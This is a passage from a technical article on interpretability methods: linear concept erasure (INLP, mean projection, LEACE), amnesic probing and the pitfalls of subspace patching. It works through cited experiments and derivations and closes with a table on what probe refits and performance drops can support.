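Jiang deleted all the collected directions at once inside the running network and, for comparison, matched random subspaces (the same number of directions, chosen at random). The table gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the network's accuracy above chance, so 1 means the network fell to chance. The ± values are standard deviations over four seeds.

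| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parity (chance 0.50)** | | | | |
| Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 ± 0.053 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 ± 0.396 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 ± 0.033 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 ± 0.045 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 ± 0.404 | 0.024 |
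| **S₃ (chance 0.17)** | | | | |
| Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 ± 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Mamba | 97 | 0.222 | 0.974 ± 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 ± 0.011 | 0.021 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.561 | 0.925 ± 0.078 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 | 0.349 | 0.853 ± 0.093 | 0.028 |

Deleting random subspaces did almost no harm, so the number of deleted directions can't explain the damage. A missing constant probably can't explain it either. A random subspace with k of n dimensions contains, on average, k/n of any fixed vector's squared length. Deleting 100 of 128 random directions therefore removes about 78% of the common mean's squared length, yet this did little harm to the networks.

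Jiang concludes that the networks depend on the readable representations, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because many of the erasures were incomplete. The procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in at least some networks for 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network. In the LSTMs trained on Parity, a new probe was still 86% accurate after the networks had lost almost all their performance. By Jiang's own argument, a loss of performance while the label is still readable doesn't show that the network needed the label.

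Most of the Parity and S₃ results also come from the last layer. Only the output layer and any final normalisation come after it. The output layer is a linear classifier for the same label, so removing everything a linear classifier can use from the last layer will almost inevitably ruin the output.

The Dyck-2 results come from earlier layers, so they are better evidence of what the rest of the network uses. Removing large random subspaces was harmful on this task, so Jiang compared losses after removing 32 directions. The transformer lost 0.83 with INLP and 0.04 with random directions. The two Mamba versions lost 0.56 and 0.67 with INLP and at most 0.03 with random directions. Random directions did more harm to the LSTM and GRU, which lost 0.28 and 0.14. Even after INLP had removed 100 directions, new probes were 31% to 45% accurate, where chance is 9%, so some of the label information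 remained. The results therefore show that the probe's directions matter more than random ones, but they don't show what would happen if the label were gone.

One Mamba network trained on Parity had the opposite result. Removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514 without hurting the network's performance. The label may have survived in a form that a linear probe couldn't read until normalisation made it readable again, or the new probe may have failed to detect a weak signal.

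### Larger models and badly chosen directions

Jiang repeated the erasure on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two pretrained language models fine-tuned on the same tasks. Their activations have 768 dimensions, and each erasure could remove at most 256 directions. Only 4 of the 16 erasures reached chance.

| Task and model | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
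|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.538 | 0.713 ± 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.635 | 0.886 ± 0.191 | 0.013 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 0.420 | 0.918 ± 0.100 | 0.418 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 0.492 | 0.713 ± 0.149 | 0.103 |

Results vary greatly between seeds, especially for Pythia on Parity, so Jiang relies on the overall pattern rather than any single row.

In these models, the layer where the probe read the label most accurately was not the layer where deleting the probe's direction lowered performance most. On Dyck-2, Mamba's probe was most accurate at layer 23 (99.0%), where deleting its direction lowered the model's performance by 0.7%. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 19 lowered performance by 46%.

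The way researchers scale the data can also make a single-direction result meaningless. Many divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ before training. To use the probe on the original activations, they must also divide each weight by σ, which enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary. For example, if two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the probe gives both a weight of 1 after scaling, its direction in the original units is (1, 100). The variance of the activations along this direction is only about 0.04% of that along an average direction, so deleting the direction changes almost nothing.

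Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance along the probe direction with the variance along random directions, and disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below three. For the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the average ratio was 1.0. Deleting the direction reduced that model's performance by only 0.02%, but erasing the larger subspace reduced it by 89%, so the small drop was not good evidence that the model didn't use the label.

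The probe and the ablation must also act on the same activations. Some software returns a Mamba layer's output separately from the running sum to which the model adds it, so the probe and the ablation can end up acting on different activations. Jiang found that the sum without the latest output differed from the correct activation by 31% of its length in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

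### Why equal class means are enough

INLP deleted dozens of directions to remove a label with only two values, and often failed. In theory, deleting one direction is enough. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all the classes have the same mean activation. With two classes, the means differ along only one direction, so removing that direction makes them equal.

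Let p be the share of positives, and let ℓ₊(x) and ℓ₋(x) be the losses when a positive or a negative gets the score x. Assume that both are convex (they curve upwards), as in logistic regression. The average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average, so for any probe

average loss ≥ p ℓ₊(w·μ₊ + b) + (1 − p) ℓ₋(w·μ₋ + b)

If μ₊ and μ₋ both equal m, both scores on the right equal w·m + b. The right-hand side is then the loss of a probe that gives every input this score. Therefore, no choice of w can achieve a lower loss than the best constant score.

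The reverse also holds. For logistic regression, the best constant predicts the probability p for every input. Starting from there with w = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to w is

−p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If the class means differ, a small step along μ₊ − μ₋ reduces the loss, so the probe can learn something.

The theorem applies to average loss, not to accuracy. Suppose three positive examples score −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three negative examples all score 0. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing. But a rule that labels anything below −0.5 positive classifies five of the six correctly.

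Mean projection applies the theorem directly by projecting out the difference between the class means. With more than two classes, it projects out the difference between each class's mean and the mean of the rest. In the two-coordinate example, it deletes only coordinate 2. INLP, starting from (−0.2, 1), would delete the only other direction in its second round, leaving every example at (0, 0), without the constant 10 that later layers might rely on.

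### How LEACE works

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the class means equal, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

LEACE subtracts the common mean m and multiplies by W, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original activation.

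With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ (computed over both classes together), this simplifies to

r(h) = h − [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) / (Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)] Δ

The fraction measures how strongly the activation expresses the label, using the filter Σ⁻¹Δ that detects it best. LEACE then subtracts that multiple of the pattern Δ. Since h − m is (1 − p)Δ for the average positive and −pΔ for the average negative, the subtraction moves both averages to m.

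In Haufe and colleagues' example, mean projection deletes coordinate 1 completely, although some of its noise can be predicted from coordinate 2. LEACE keeps the predictable part. With equal classes, the average squared change is 2.67 for LEACE and 3.27 for mean projection.

LEACE is an affine function, which means that it multiplies the activation by a matrix and then adds a constant. Writing A for I − W⁺PW,

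r(h) = Ah + (m − Am)

The constant limits how much the erasure changes the activations. Without it, the average activation would move from m to Am, and the average squared change would increase by the squared length of that shift. With it, the average stays at m, as in mean ablation. The constant isn't needed to hide the label, because adding the same vector to both classes can't make their means differ.

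Erasure differs from steering, although both can make the class means equal. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that the smallest steering change that makes the means equal is to add the difference between them to the examples of one class, so that they resemble examples of the other. Erasing toxicity leaves a model less able to tell toxic text from harmless text, and the paper points out that the model might then write toxic text more often. If toxic output increases after erasure, the model may therefore have been using the information to avoid toxicity.

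### Amnesic probing

In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers check that a probe can read a property, erase that property, and measure how much the model's performance falls. They compare the fall with the effect of deleting random directions. They also add the correct labels back to see whether performance recovers.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the three erasure methods on BERT. They erased grammatical relations (41 labels), detailed parts of speech (45) and broad parts of speech (12). They then measured how often BERT predicted the right word when that word was visible in its input. Before any erasure, it did so 94.1% of the time.

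| Property and method | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relations (most common label 11.4%)** | | | | |
| INLP | 779 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 14.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 14.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| **Detailed parts of speech (13.2%)** | | | | |
| INLP | 765 | 10.8% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
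| Mean projection | 45 | 16.7% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 16.3% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| **Broad parts of speech (31.8%)** | | | | |
| INLP | 240 | 33.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 12 | 24.1% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 12 | 25.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Mean projection and LEACE made the labels about as hard to read as INLP did, while deleting far fewer directions. They also affected word prediction clearly more than random deletions did. In two of the three cases, INLP harmed word prediction less than deleting random directions did, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take as a sign that INLP's results can't show what the model uses.

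That comparison is unfair to INLP because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions deletes everything. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them deletes less. In a second version of the experiment, with the word hidden from BERT, removing 738 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. A random control should match the number of independent dimensions INLP removes rather than the number of directions it finds.

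For grammatical relations, a new probe was 14.3% accurate after either mean projection or LEACE, but mean projection reduced word accuracy by 14.6 percentage points and LEACE by 7.3. About half the damage from mean projection therefore probably came from something other than removing the label information a probe can read, possibly the shift in the average activation, which LEACE avoids.

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back, accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, and to between 87% and 97% after INLP. The size of the recovery is hard to interpret because this test used a simplified output stage. With that stage, accuracy after mean projection was only 0.2% to 1.2% before they added the labels. All the figures come from a single run.

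### Labels that survive within subgroups

A probe can be at chance over a whole dataset and still read the label within parts of it. Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one. An activation has one coordinate, which is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, minus 0.6 if there is a tube. The coordinate averages 0.2 both with a tube (0.8 − 0.6) and without one, so a linear probe for the tube learns nothing. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube lowers the coordinate by 0.6.

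He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable. If two labels are associated, and erasure equalises the overall means for one label while the other remains linearly readable, the erased label must still affect the mean in at least one subgroup.

A test of LEACE used 19,237 chest X-rays and activations from the image model RAD-DINO. About 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE guarantees this result on the fitting data, so it is not evidence about new data.

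For new patients, He and colleagues also gave their classifiers the diagnosis and scored them within each diagnosis group. After erasure, the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870. The linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.606. Some of what remained came from sampling error. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same activations they tested, the linear classifier still reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other.

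They also developed a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis group. It left the tube about as readable within groups (0.767) as ordinary LEACE did, but a linear probe for a collapsed lung lost only 0.042 in AUROC, compared with 0.176 after ordinary LEACE. However, the tube stays readable over the whole dataset, because the diagnosis helps to predict it.

The same problem can arise when a concept is more common in one prompt template than in another. A refit test should therefore score the new probe within each template, on examples not used to fit either the eraser or the probe.

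A larger gap in the guarantee is that it doesn't cover nonlinear probes. He et al. applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four image models. On new images, linear classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use a label that LEACE has hidden from every linear probe. He et al. studied what outsiders could infer from stored activations, not whether the image models used the labels.

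Later layers can sometimes also recompute the label from other information. To prevent this, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

### Changing the output for the wrong reason

An intervention can also change a network's output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes this effect in subspace activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one input but replace the activation's component along some direction with the component from another input. If the output changes to match the second input, researchers usually conclude that the direction carries the relevant information.

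A small example shows how that conclusion can be wrong. Suppose coordinate 1 is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, and the rest of the network does not use it. Coordinate 2 is a dormant pathway, meaning that it is 0 for every input but the network would respond if it changed.

Patching a negative, (−1, 0), with the component of a positive, (1, 0), along the direction (1, 1) gives (0, 1). Coordinate 2 has moved away from 0, so the output changes, and it changes differently for positives and negatives. Patching either coordinate alone would have no effect, because coordinate 1 does not influence the output and coordinate 2 is the same in both inputs.

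The same thing can happen in an ablation. Deleting the direction (1, 1) turns the positive into (0.5, −0.5) and the negative into (−0.5, 0.5). Coordinate 2, which used to be constant, now depends on the label, and the network may now make errors even though it never used the label. Mean ablation doesn't help when the classes are equal in size, because the mean is then zero. Mean projection avoids the problem because it deletes only coordinate 1.

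Makelov and colleagues warn especially about methods that search for a direction by maximising its effect on the output, because this can find a mixture like (1, 1). In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad and would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those experiments trained and evaluated the directions. These objections concern how to define the problem and how often it occurs. The arithmetic above still holds, so it is worth patching the parts of a direction separately.

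An intervention on the right concept can also look more specific than it is. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that chooses moves without searching ahead. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally leave its line because that would expose its king to attack. A linear probe detected pins much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network or with random labels, and patching along the difference in means changed the network's evaluation of positions.

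The study also patched along a placebo direction for a broader concept, in which a rook, bishop or queen merely lines up with the king. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but patching along it had a larger effect than a patch of the same size along the pin direction. The network's recommended move rarely changed, although its evaluation often moved into a different category.

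Every pin involves such a line-up, so the placebo has some relevant content, and the network may well use the broader concept. The result still undermines the claim that the effect was specific to pins. Random directions wouldn't have revealed this, because most of them have nothing to do with chess. A direction for a closely related concept is a more demanding control. The effect to measure is the one on the behaviour in question, here the choice of move.

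### What a refit result and a drop in performance support together

In the table, "no" means a new probe with an intercept performs at chance on unseen examples, both overall and within each template. The conclusions assume that the ablation didn't change the average activation, and that the layer isn't the last one before an output layer that predicts the same label.

| Can a new probe still read the label? | Drop in task performance | What researchers can conclude |
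|---|---|---|
| Yes | Large | The network is sensitive to this change. It may have used this copy of the label, or the deletion may have activated a dormant pathway. The drop doesn't show that it needs the label. |
| Yes | Small or none | The network can manage without this direction. It may be using the label from another one. |
| Partly | Larger than for matched random subspaces | The deleted directions matter more than random ones. How much of the drop is due to the label is unknown. |
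| Only within templates or subgroups | Any | The erasure is incomplete, so the result supports no more than the rows above. |
| No | About the same as for matched random subspaces | Deleting this many dimensions is harmful in itself. The result is not evidence that the network needs the label. |
| No | Much larger than for matched random subspaces | The network probably needs the linearly readable label at this layer, or something that the erasure removed along with it. |
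| No | Small or none | The network doesn't need the label in linearly readable form at this layer. It may use a nonlinear form or work the label out again later. |
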